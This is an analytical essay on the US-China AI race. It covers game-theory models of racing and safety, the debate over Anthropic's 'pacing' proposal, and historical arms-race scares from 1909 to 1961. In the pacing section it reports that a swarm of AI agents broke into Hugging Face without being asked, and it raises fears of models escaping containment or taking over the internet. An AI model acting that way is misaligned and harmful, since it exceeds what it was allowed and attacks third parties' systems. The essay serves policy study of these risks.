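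Researchers have used game theory to test the claim that America must hurry because China will keep going anyway, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they assume a rival will do.

### Does racing pay whatever the rival does?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start by granting much of what supporters of a race believe, including that the first country with AGI could dominate the others. They describe the supporters' view as a prisoner's dilemma, using numbers that only rank the outcomes. If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer 3.

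Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think supporters of racing overrate the payoff of 4 for racing while the rival holds back. Racing makes developers more likely to lose control of AGI, for example, which would hurt the winner as much as anyone. If the extra danger lowers that payoff below 3, the payoff when both sides hold back, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too.

They also count preventive war among the dangers, especially if a rival can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

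Some critics of racing accept that it may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they argue that one country's choice affects the other's. An American crash programme could give China a reason to start its own.

A stronger argument for speed is that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and those models may also help with the research, so slowing AI down could slow safety work too. This is a good reason not to stop altogether, but a weaker reason to race, because researchers also need time to act on what they learn before the next model arrives.

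### How a narrow lead reduces safety

Much later work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be. The model uses four quantities:

- *c* is a team's capability.
- *s* is its safety level, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. It is also the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
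- Δ is the lead, meaning the difference in capability between the top two teams.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins. At 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses

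*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

Armstrong and colleagues give this result with little algebra, but it follows from the runner-up's choice. Suppose the leader picks safety level *s*. The runner-up is Δ behind, so it can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also what winning would be worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is tempting when

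*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore be as careful as Δ/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, and it never needs to go above 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. Its expected payoff from holding back is 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. If the lead halves to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Doubling the enmity instead would have the same effect.

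The formula measures a lead not in months but as a fraction of what a team would gain by dropping every precaution, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of that gain. If full precautions take a year, the American lead of about six and a half months is 0.54. With enmity of 0.5, the United States could then be completely safe. If full precautions take three years, the same lead is only 0.18, and the safety level falls to 0.36.

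Precautions may also be taking longer. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of getting AI to do a task is falling quickly, while checking the result still takes scarce human time. If so, companies will save more and more by skipping checks, and a six-month lead will add less safety than it used to.

Companies seem to trade safety for speed. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage observes that outside testers got between a few days and a few weeks with a new model in 2025. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He thinks better testing procedures explain only part of the change. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

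The formula gives some support to the case for investing. A longer lead allows more safety, as Anthropic argues, provided that the rival doesn't match the investment and the leader uses the extra time for precautions. But the model takes each team's capability as given and doesn't let teams buy more chips, so it can't show whether investing would lengthen the lead or only provoke the rival.

A larger lead may not help if the rivals are bitter enemies. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* also models a race between a leader and a laggard. According to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), it finds that a larger gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. A country that is far behind and terrified of losing may take risks that a closer competitor wouldn't.

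### When rivals can't see each other's progress

AI companies keep much of their work secret, so a leader often doesn't know how far ahead it is. Armstrong and colleagues find that if each of two teams knows only its own capability, each team chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. The formula doesn't include the size of the lead because neither team knows it.

Hiding the gap between rivals can make the race safer. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.2, the runner-up's is 1.1 and enmity is 0.5. If both can see how close they are, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2. If neither can, the leader knows only that it is strong and chooses 0.8. But a weak leader may cut its precautions unnecessarily. With capabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the leader would choose 0.4 if it could see its rival's capability and only 0.2 if it couldn't.

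Armstrong and colleagues conclude that having more information often makes a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this depends partly on how much luck affects who wins. In the Armstrong model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add a quantity called decisiveness, *m*, which sets how reliably a small advantage leads to a win. If one side is ahead by *k* after subtracting the effort it puts into safety, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)).

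When *m* is very large, the slightest advantage guarantees a win, and the leader's safety level is again min(1, Δ/*e*). Two hostile countries that can see they are evenly matched then take enormous risks. When *m* is small, cutting corners gains little, and seeing each other's progress helps because a country that knows it is far behind may stop trying. In one example with very high enmity, letting the countries see each other's progress becomes more dangerous than hiding it once *m* rises above 6. When *m* is 6, an advantage of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

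Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to be more decisive when a new technology builds on an existing one. AI fits that description as long as companies improve their models mainly by adding chips and data. If AGI needs a new idea, luck will matter more and visible progress should be less dangerous.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, the race gets riskier, because part of the benefit of each side's caution goes to the other. This seems closer to AI today, where companies that come second release their models anyway.

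### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter anyone

One might expect countries to slow down if a mistake could be bad enough. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, that they might not. In his model two players decide when to deploy AGI. The prize is worth *V*, deploying costs *I*, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, both players lose *D*. When the winner takes everything, going first is worth

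π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and going second is worth −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same on both lines. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves π*V* − *I*, so a player prefers to go first whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the prize is worth 25, deploying reduces a player's payoff by 10, the AI is 80% likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would reduce each player's payoff by 100. Going first is worth 20 − 20 − 10, or −10, and going second is worth −20. Both are losses, but a player who has to choose between them will deploy. If a catastrophe would reduce each payoff by 200 instead, the figures become −30 and −40, so going first is still better by 10.

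Tan calls the range of prizes that produce this outcome the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 12.5 to 37.5. If *D* doubles, the upper end rises to 62.5, because a worse catastrophe makes deployment not worthwhile even at some higher prizes, without making anyone more willing to wait.

The result needs several assumptions:

- The loser gets little or nothing.
- A catastrophe costs both players the same, whoever causes it.
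- Both players' systems are equally likely to be safe.
- If one player waits, the other deploys.

The result depends mostly on the last of these assumptions. If neither player deployed, each would get 0, which is better than −10. A player who expected its rival to wait would then have good reason to wait too, and a larger *D* would make it more careful. Tan replies that he is describing a race already under way, in which the other side accelerates by default. That may be true near the end of a race, but it treats as fixed most of what diplomats would try to change.

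In Tan's model, waiting also makes the AI safer because researchers have more time. But each player only compares going first with going second at a given moment, and never considers waiting a year to deploy a safer AI.

The problem gets worse without the assumption that both companies' AIs are equally safe. Suppose a company thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the company gains an extra 10 from going first, because it believes it is protecting the world from its rival's AI. That gain covers the whole cost of deployment, so the company would deploy an AI with almost no other value. If both companies think this way, at least one is wrong about whose AI is safer, and both hurry to deploy. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

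Tan proposes sharing the prize or making the first player deposit a large sum, which it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. In the example, the loser would need 40% of the prize, or the first player would have to deposit 200, twice the loss from global ruin. Tan admits that nobody could deposit that much, but he thinks smaller sums would still help.

### When self-interest favours a pause

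*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins. *C* is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning safely, so a *C* of 3 means a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning safely would be good.

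For two states that are level, in a race where the winner takes everything, the formulas in the paper's main example give these results:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, each state should race whatever the other does.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state should pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state should pause even if the other races.

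In the middle range, both states want a pause, but neither trusts the other to keep to it. The thresholds also fall if winning matters less. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, a joint pause becomes stable at a *C* of about 0.8. James Fearon argues that AGI wouldn't let one nuclear power conquer another. If he is right, winning matters less, so a pause is easier to sustain.

Two states will find it harder to agree on a pause when one is ahead. Suppose one state has a 73% chance of winning when both take the same care. It would join a pause once *C* passed about 0.4, but the state behind would not join until *C* passed about 2.8. The leader expects to win anyway, while the follower would be giving up its best chance of catching up. If the United States proposed a pause while it was ahead, China would probably be the harder side to persuade.

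"Pause" is a loose term in this model, though, because when both states pause, one of them still develops superintelligence, and does so safely. A pausing state also has an 18% chance of beating a racing state that started level with it. If pausing meant stopping, it would have no chance, and the harm from a catastrophe would cancel out of its decision whenever its rival raced, as it does for Tan. The claim that a state should pause whatever its rival does depends on pausing states continuing development. The claim that two states might both prefer careful development to a race is more convincing.

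Roussel and colleagues also argue that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and the White House has since made winning the race its policy. The evidence also mostly covers the views of researchers and the public, while the model depends on national leaders believing in the danger. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

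### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A country that is falling behind could also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's founder Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage a rival's project if it came close to giving that rival dominance. They could start by spying and secretly damaging training runs, then move to open cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. If every government expects this, none should gain from seeking dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

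The threat works only if a government can tell how close its rival is. In her chapter, political scientist Sarah Kreps notes that important progress in AI sits in datasets, private code and computing clusters that outsiders can't easily assess. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which is ahead. For example, satellite images can show a large data centre but not that researchers have found a way to get twice as much from it.

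Even a government with good spies would have to decide when to act. Mutual assured destruction has a fairly clear trigger, an attack, but AI research has no obvious equivalent. For example, Claude's share of Anthropic's research has grown quickly without reaching a point where a rival would plainly have been entitled to sabotage the company. A rival that waits for proof may act too late, but acting early risks attacking an ordinary business. In Jack Levy's terms, such sabotage would be prevention rather than pre-emption, so better intelligence might improve the timing without removing the motive.

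The most serious objection to attacking a rival's AI projects is the risk of escalation, since the targets would be in countries with nuclear weapons. Even secret sabotage, which seems safer than a missile strike, could escalate because the victim may blame the wrong country or mistake an accident for an attack. Karl Mueller argues that threats of retaliation deter much less when nobody can tell who carried out an attack. The leading side can also protect its projects by hiding or fortifying them, though a rival might take this as a sign that the leader is about to pull far ahead.

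These objections cast doubt on whether the threat of sabotage would keep the peace, but they don't rule out sabotage itself. A country might fail to deter its rival, panic and attack anyway, and the leading country might race faster to finish before that happens. Mueller also discusses reassurance, such as sharing technology, which would give the weaker side less reason to attack.

### Could a faster race be safer?

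Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long approach to AGI, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are, so they assume the worst and arm against it. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Moving faster would shorten the approach to AGI. AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and so avoid some crises that begin with a misunderstanding.

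Her argument depends on how much racing raises the yearly risk. Suppose the slow route takes 25 years, with a 2% chance of a disastrous war each year. The total risk is about 40%. If racing cuts the time to 10 years and leaves the yearly risk unchanged, the total falls to about 18%. But if racing raises the yearly risk to 5%, the total is again about 40%, and the world has had less time to make AI safe.

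Kreps wants the race to be fairly open, with governments able to follow each other's test results and computing power, but racing countries have good reasons to hide both. She acknowledges that an open country could lose out to a secretive one, but hopes that rivals will still share enough to avoid disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues give another reason to doubt this approach. They find that openness can make a race more dangerous when two hostile countries are nearly level and small leads are decisive.

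She also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it arrives around 2028, as Anthropic expects, the ambiguous period will be short whatever anyone does, and racing could shorten it by only a year or two. Brundage, who expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task by the end of 2027, draws the opposite conclusion and wants common safety standards that governments can verify. Her argument is strongest for people who expect AGI to take decades, but they have the least reason to worry about a six-month lead.

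## The case for spending part of a lead on caution

A country that is ahead in AI could use part of its lead to test its models more carefully and still stay ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for "pacing", in which companies keep improving their models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. First, he writes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worries that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He thinks researchers can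 learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of study would greatly reduce the risk.

### Amodei's three steps

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees. CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* adds that they could publish their findings without the company's interference. Anthropic has committed to this step whatever its competitors do.
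- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and a limit on the speed of unchecked progress. A model that could escape ordinary containment, for example, would need certification before its developer went further. Since competitors who agree to slow down may look like a cartel, Amodei wants the US government to grant an exemption from antitrust law.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. A ban on certain dangerous uses would be the easiest to agree. A limit on the overall speed of AI development would be much harder, because a country could gain so much by cheating.

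In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI's self-improvement. He still rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable".

These proposals leave many details undecided. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, which lets opponents of pacing attack plans its supporters don't endorse. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, want the government to prepare now for a slowdown, using measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small.

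### Enlarging a lead while spending it

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down by themselves only so far, because Chinese projects could move ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their lead (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). He also wants that lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, and asks for tighter chip controls and action against unauthorised distillation.

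A country can widen a lead while spending it, but Amodei's dates make that difficult. He thinks his measures could widen the lead over three to five years, while the swarm he fears could arrive within one year. The present lead of six and a half months is also too short to provide the extra year or two he wants. If China carries on at the same speed, American companies can delay by a total of six and a half months before the lead is gone. Working at three-quarters of their normal speed, they would use it up in 26 months.

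Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks even that is far too little. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, so America probably needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would restart research, but go only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

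Amodei admits that being ahead has another drawback. A leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but it also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that it can to some extent, but thinks the example works better from the front.

### Slowing down with nine times the compute

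Parrack thinks America has room to slow down because its real advantage is in compute, where he puts the ratio at nine to one. He uses "pacing" to mean running AI research below full speed, for example by capping the compute companies devote to it, while continuing to put AI to use.

His estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast implies that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. The leading American company could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with about 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese company, it would move about 1.4 times as fast, so its lead would grow even while it put some compute toward caution.

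Compute also runs AI workers. Parrack argues that nine times the compute would let America field several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker, and he treats nine as a low estimate. If China has 1 unit of compute, America has 9, and each spends half a unit on research, America has 8.5 units left for everything else and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four American companies each spent half a unit, the ratio would fall to 14 to 1.

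Parrack also doubts that pacing would cause much delay. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that.

If American research runs 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, as Parrack estimates, the lead should be growing by almost six months a year. Yet Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average. Either extra compute speeds up research less than Parrack thinks, or Chinese companies are getting help from somewhere.

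### Why a slower leader slows its follower

ChinaTalk argues that America helps China progress because a follower can copy what works. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without a leader to follow.

The second figure builds on the Institute for Progress's estimate that a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth about 13 months. The institute used evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to work out that distillation recovers about half of that time. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth a bit more, partly because a follower can wait for expensive training data to get cheaper.

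If so, a follower has less to copy when the leader slows down. Suppose a Chinese company working alone would progress half as fast as the American leader does today, which is close to what Parrack's figure of 1.9 implies. The company gets the rest of its speed from copying the leader, and copying adds more speed the further behind it is. At a gap of 6.5 months of progress, the two companies move at the same speed, so the gap stays constant.

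Now the American company slows to 75% of its old speed. The gap shrinks at first, but a smaller gap leaves less to copy, so the Chinese company slows down too. The table measures the gap in months of progress at the old American speed.

| Time since the slowdown | Gap if China keeps its speed | Gap if half of China's speed comes from drafting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 3.8 |
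| Eventually | China is ahead | 3.25 |

In this example, America loses half its lead and keeps the other half indefinitely. China catches up only if America slows below China's unaided speed, which is 50% here. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that America would lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it, under limits on compute or automated research.

ChinaTalk expects a better result if companies keep developing at full speed but wait longer to release new models. If drafting, or learning from American models, is worth six months to Chinese companies, and American companies delay release by an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. The true gap between the two might stay the same or even widen. The delay would give testers more time, but it wouldn't slow the growth of capability inside the companies, which is Amodei's main worry.

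The value of drafting is much less certain than these figures suggest, because it depends on the compute ratio. ChinaTalk notes that each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, so if a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, a ninefold advantage is worth about 10 and a 3.5-fold advantage only about 6. The 3.5-fold ratio is Parrack's comparison between two individual companies, which is relevant because models are trained by companies rather than countries. If that is the right ratio to use, compute alone explains nearly the whole American lead. Drafting would then add very little to China's speed, and a slower America would not slow China much.

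### When slowing down would lose the lead

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and America couldn't. If four equal Chinese companies combined, the new company would have four times the compute of each, slightly more than the leading American company. Its unaided speed would double under the square-root rule, from half the American speed to the same speed. America would then have no room to slow down unless its own companies pooled theirs too.

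Failed export controls would have a similar effect. If smuggling or foreign data centres doubled a Chinese company's compute, its unaided speed would rise from 50% to about 70%. An American company that had slowed to 75% would have almost no lead left. Amodei has good reason to ask for chip controls along with a slowdown, because the controls determine how much of a slowdown is safe.

Theft could suddenly wipe out the lead. Parrack says American companies aren't on course to protect their models from a foreign government and would probably need help to do it. But a company that races can be robbed as easily as one that slows down, and slowing down gives a company time to improve its security. The risk of theft is a reason not to rely on any lead, so it also counts against racing.

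### Why secrecy tempts companies to cheat

Holding models back makes them harder to copy, but it also hides a company's progress from competitors who have agreed to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this problem in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, using a model of two profit-seeking companies. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each company chooses how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. A disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen at any moment while either company's AI is ahead of safety research, but not otherwise. A company's profit grows at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's improves.

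In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety research. The result depends on how large λ is:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a slowdown.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, they can sustain a slowdown, and racing regardless of what happens is no longer in their interest.

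With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3. Pacing is then worth 0.40 to each company, and racing is worth 0.345. Both prefer pacing, but a company can't get 0.40 by slowing down alone if its rival will race regardless.

Two companies can sustain a slowdown if each threatens to race from then on if the other cheats. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat gets weaker as the deployment lag, the time between developing a model and releasing it, gets longer. A company can cheat in secret during the lag. Its rival starts racing only when the new model appears, and the rival's faster models then take just as long to reach the market. The company that cheated has a lead in the meantime.

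In the example, pacing is worth 0.40. Cheating is worth less than that with no lag (0.345) or a lag of half a period (0.395), but with a lag of a full period it is worth 0.41, and the slowdown collapses. A period here is long enough for racing to multiply a company's profit by about seven if its rival stands still. Above the upper threshold, the lag makes no difference because racing is too dangerous even for a company that nobody catches.

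ChinaTalk favours longer delays before release and Fudenberg and Koh warn against them, but they describe different situations. ChinaTalk assumes that America acts alone and wants to leave China less to copy. Fudenberg and Koh assume that two rivals want to keep a bargain, and their model leaves out copying. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help with both problems inside America, because they could check an unreleased model without giving competitors anything to copy. They couldn't reassure anyone about Chinese companies unless Beijing let them in.

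The model also fits badly with Amodei's wish to keep the lead as large as possible. In the version without a lag, a company that is ahead gives up its whole lead in exchange for safety. It waits while the follower races to catch up, and the two slow down together once they are level.

### Objections in Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that America must not lose its lead, and Leavy (2026) sides with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Their objection is strongest against a slowdown longer than the lead, which Amodei also opposes. Its strength against a shorter slowdown depends on how fast China would advance without American models to copy.

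NDTV says that Trump and Amodei agree on keeping China behind. But Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, which would raise China's unaided speed if it bought them. Beijing has so far avoided them to build up its own chip industry. Stricter controls are also risky, because China could respond by restricting the rare earths that American missiles and drones need.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't trust Amodei to set the pace. Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public, so a slowdown could protect its position. That is a good argument for having governments write the rules, but it has little bearing on how fast AI should develop.

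Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times newspaper called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The complaint has some basis, since Amodei does want to keep chips from China and stay as far ahead as possible, whatever his reasons. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants America to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

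### How to tell who is right

The best evidence would be the speed of Chinese progress after American companies slowed down. Chinese models would keep improving at the same rate if Trump is right, but would slow down as well if ChinaTalk is right. OpenAI's cancelled release is a poor test, because Chinese companies could still learn from its competitors' models.

Even with a real slowdown, it might take a long time to learn which prediction is right. In the earlier example, the two predictions for the gap differ by only one month after a year, which would be hard to detect, and by more than three months after two years.

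Researchers would also have to stop dating models by their public release. Suppose American companies start holding each model back for an extra six months. A Chinese model that matches an American one that was ready for release six and a half months ago would seem to be only two weeks behind, although nothing had changed inside the companies. Officials could mistake this for a closing window and call off a slowdown that was working. Embedded evaluators could prevent this mistake by recording when each model first reached a given level of capability.

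## Naval, atomic and missile programmes, 1909 to 1961

Governments worried about closing strategic windows long before AI. Britain in 1909 and the United States in the 1940s and 1950s rushed to build weapons because they thought a rival was overtaking them. The archives are now open, so historians can compare what officials feared with what the rival had. They have more difficulty estimating how much the fear added to the budget, because each government would have spent some of the money anyway.

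### The dreadnought scare

In 1909 the strongest warship was the dreadnought, a type of large battleship named after a British ship of 1906. Britain aimed to have more modern battleships than the next two naval powers combined. It knew roughly how many Germany would have, because German law set the building timetable. But late in 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, learned that German shipyards were gathering material for ships they were not due to start until April 1909.

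Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, compares the Admiralty's forecasts with the outcome. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. It later raised that forecast to 17 and thought 21 were possible, while Britain would have 18. Germany actually had 10 that spring.

Most of the reports behind the forecast were true. The British naval attaché in Berlin confirmed that Germany had promised contracts early. Trevor Dawson of the arms firm Vickers couldn't get into a shipyard in Danzig, so he walked out onto the sea ice to look at it. He saw workers building the keel of a battleship whose contract wasn't due until April. At the end of March, Admiral Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval programme, admitted that he had promised two contracts early, but said he had done it to get a better price.

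The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships started early would also be ready early. Its intelligence chief thought Germany could finish a battleship in 30 to 36 months, but German yards needed 36 to 40. British visitors had seen the modern shipyards and gun factories, but not the late inspections, the hasty design changes or the slow deliveries from the one combine that made nearly all the armour.

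The Admiralty may have had the right explanation before the panic began. Philip Dumas, the previous attaché, later wrote that he had reported in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships early to keep shipyard workers employed during a slump. Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, gave almost the same reason in a letter that month. Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, publicly accepted this explanation in 1911, when he told Parliament that Germany had acted "only for financial and labour reasons" (Hansard, 1911).

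Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. For 1909, ministers who wanted to save money, led by David Lloyd George, would accept four, while the Admiralty asked for six and then eight. The government ordered four and took the power to order four more. McKenna gave his alarming forecast on 16 March and corrected it 13 days later, after Germany said it wouldn't have even 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. In July the government decided to build the other four anyway.

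The MP Robert Harcourt later asked McKenna the reason for those four ships, since the prime minister had justified them only by the possibility that Germany would have 17. McKenna replied that the answer was too long for a parliamentary question, according to Hansard. In 1909 he had pointed to new battleships in Austria and Italy.

Britain would almost certainly have built the first four ships without the scare, so the scare can explain at most half of the programme. But it did more than bring orders forward, because the government ordered another five ships the following year. Without the extra four, Britain would have had 16 dreadnoughts in 1912, against Germany's 13 at the end of that year. The forecast was wrong, but a three-ship lead would still have been thin for a country that depended on its navy to protect its food supply and prevent invasion.

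Lloyd George dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip", and some historians suspect that the Admiralty exaggerated the threat to get a bigger budget. Seligmann thinks the admirals were sincere. McKenna had taken office as a critic of naval spending, so asking for eight ships embarrassed him politically. One admiral gave the figures of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a colleague, whom he had no reason to deceive. The Admiralty also wanted someone unprejudiced to confirm the warnings of H. H. Mulliner, an arms manufacturer who would profit from British orders. Dawson's firm, Vickers, would profit too, but the Admiralty trusted him, presumably because he had served in the navy.

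### The fear of a German atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. They had good reason to, as German scientists had started uranium research two years before the Americans, according to HistoryNet. The Germans had also quickly repaired a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is used in reactors, after the Allies attacked it.

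In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. He assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans and might have started earlier, but he had no intelligence about their programme. The laboratory he ran stood to gain if the government believed him.

Compton was right about what the Germans knew, but they didn't use that knowledge as he had expected. By the end of 1942 they had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum, and they never organised their research into an industrial programme. British intelligence had worked this out by the end of 1943. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wouldn't rely on the British conclusion, because nobody could prove that Germany had no hidden programme.

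The proof came from the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies to find German scientists and their papers. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, recalls in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* that documents he found in Strasbourg in November 1944 showed that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. The United States did not test its first atomic bomb until eight months later.

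President Truman put the cost of the project at $2 billion when he announced the bombing of Hiroshima. By the time Goudsmit reached Strasbourg, the government had already built most of the huge plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bomb, and it was still at war with Japan. Finishing the bomb therefore cost much less than building one from scratch. Suppose a government thinks a bomb is worth $1 billion if no rival is building one. It wouldn't start a $2 billion project in that case. But if it has already spent $1.5 billion when it learns that its rival has given up, it will carry on, because another $0.5 billion buys a bomb worth $1 billion.

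The scientist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory once it was clear that Germany wasn't a competitor, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the aim had shifted from deterring a German bomb to using an American one against Japan.

Germany is a rough guide to what the United States might have done without a rival. In 1942 German scientists knew about as much as the Americans, but they doubted that anyone else would succeed soon, and Germany kept its programme small. This suggests that fear of a rival greatly increased American spending, though the comparison is imperfect because Germany also had less money and industry to spare. Without a rival, the United States would probably still have built a bomb eventually, but perhaps not during the war.

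### The missile gap

Gresham explains that many Americans in the mid-1950s feared a "bomber gap" because they believed the Soviet Union had built a huge force of strategic bombers. Congress paid for extra B-52 bombers before spy-plane photographs showed that the Soviet force was much smaller.

A bigger scare began in 1957. In August the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The Gaither committee, a group of outside experts advising President Eisenhower, then called for 600 American ICBMs. Eisenhower turned down many of its other proposals, including a vast programme of fallout shelters.

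The best-known number from the scare is 500 Soviet ICBMs. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviet Union could have that many in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. According to a footnote in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958), the analysts had picked the number arbitrarily to illustrate what Soviet industry could produce. They weren't predicting that it would build that many.

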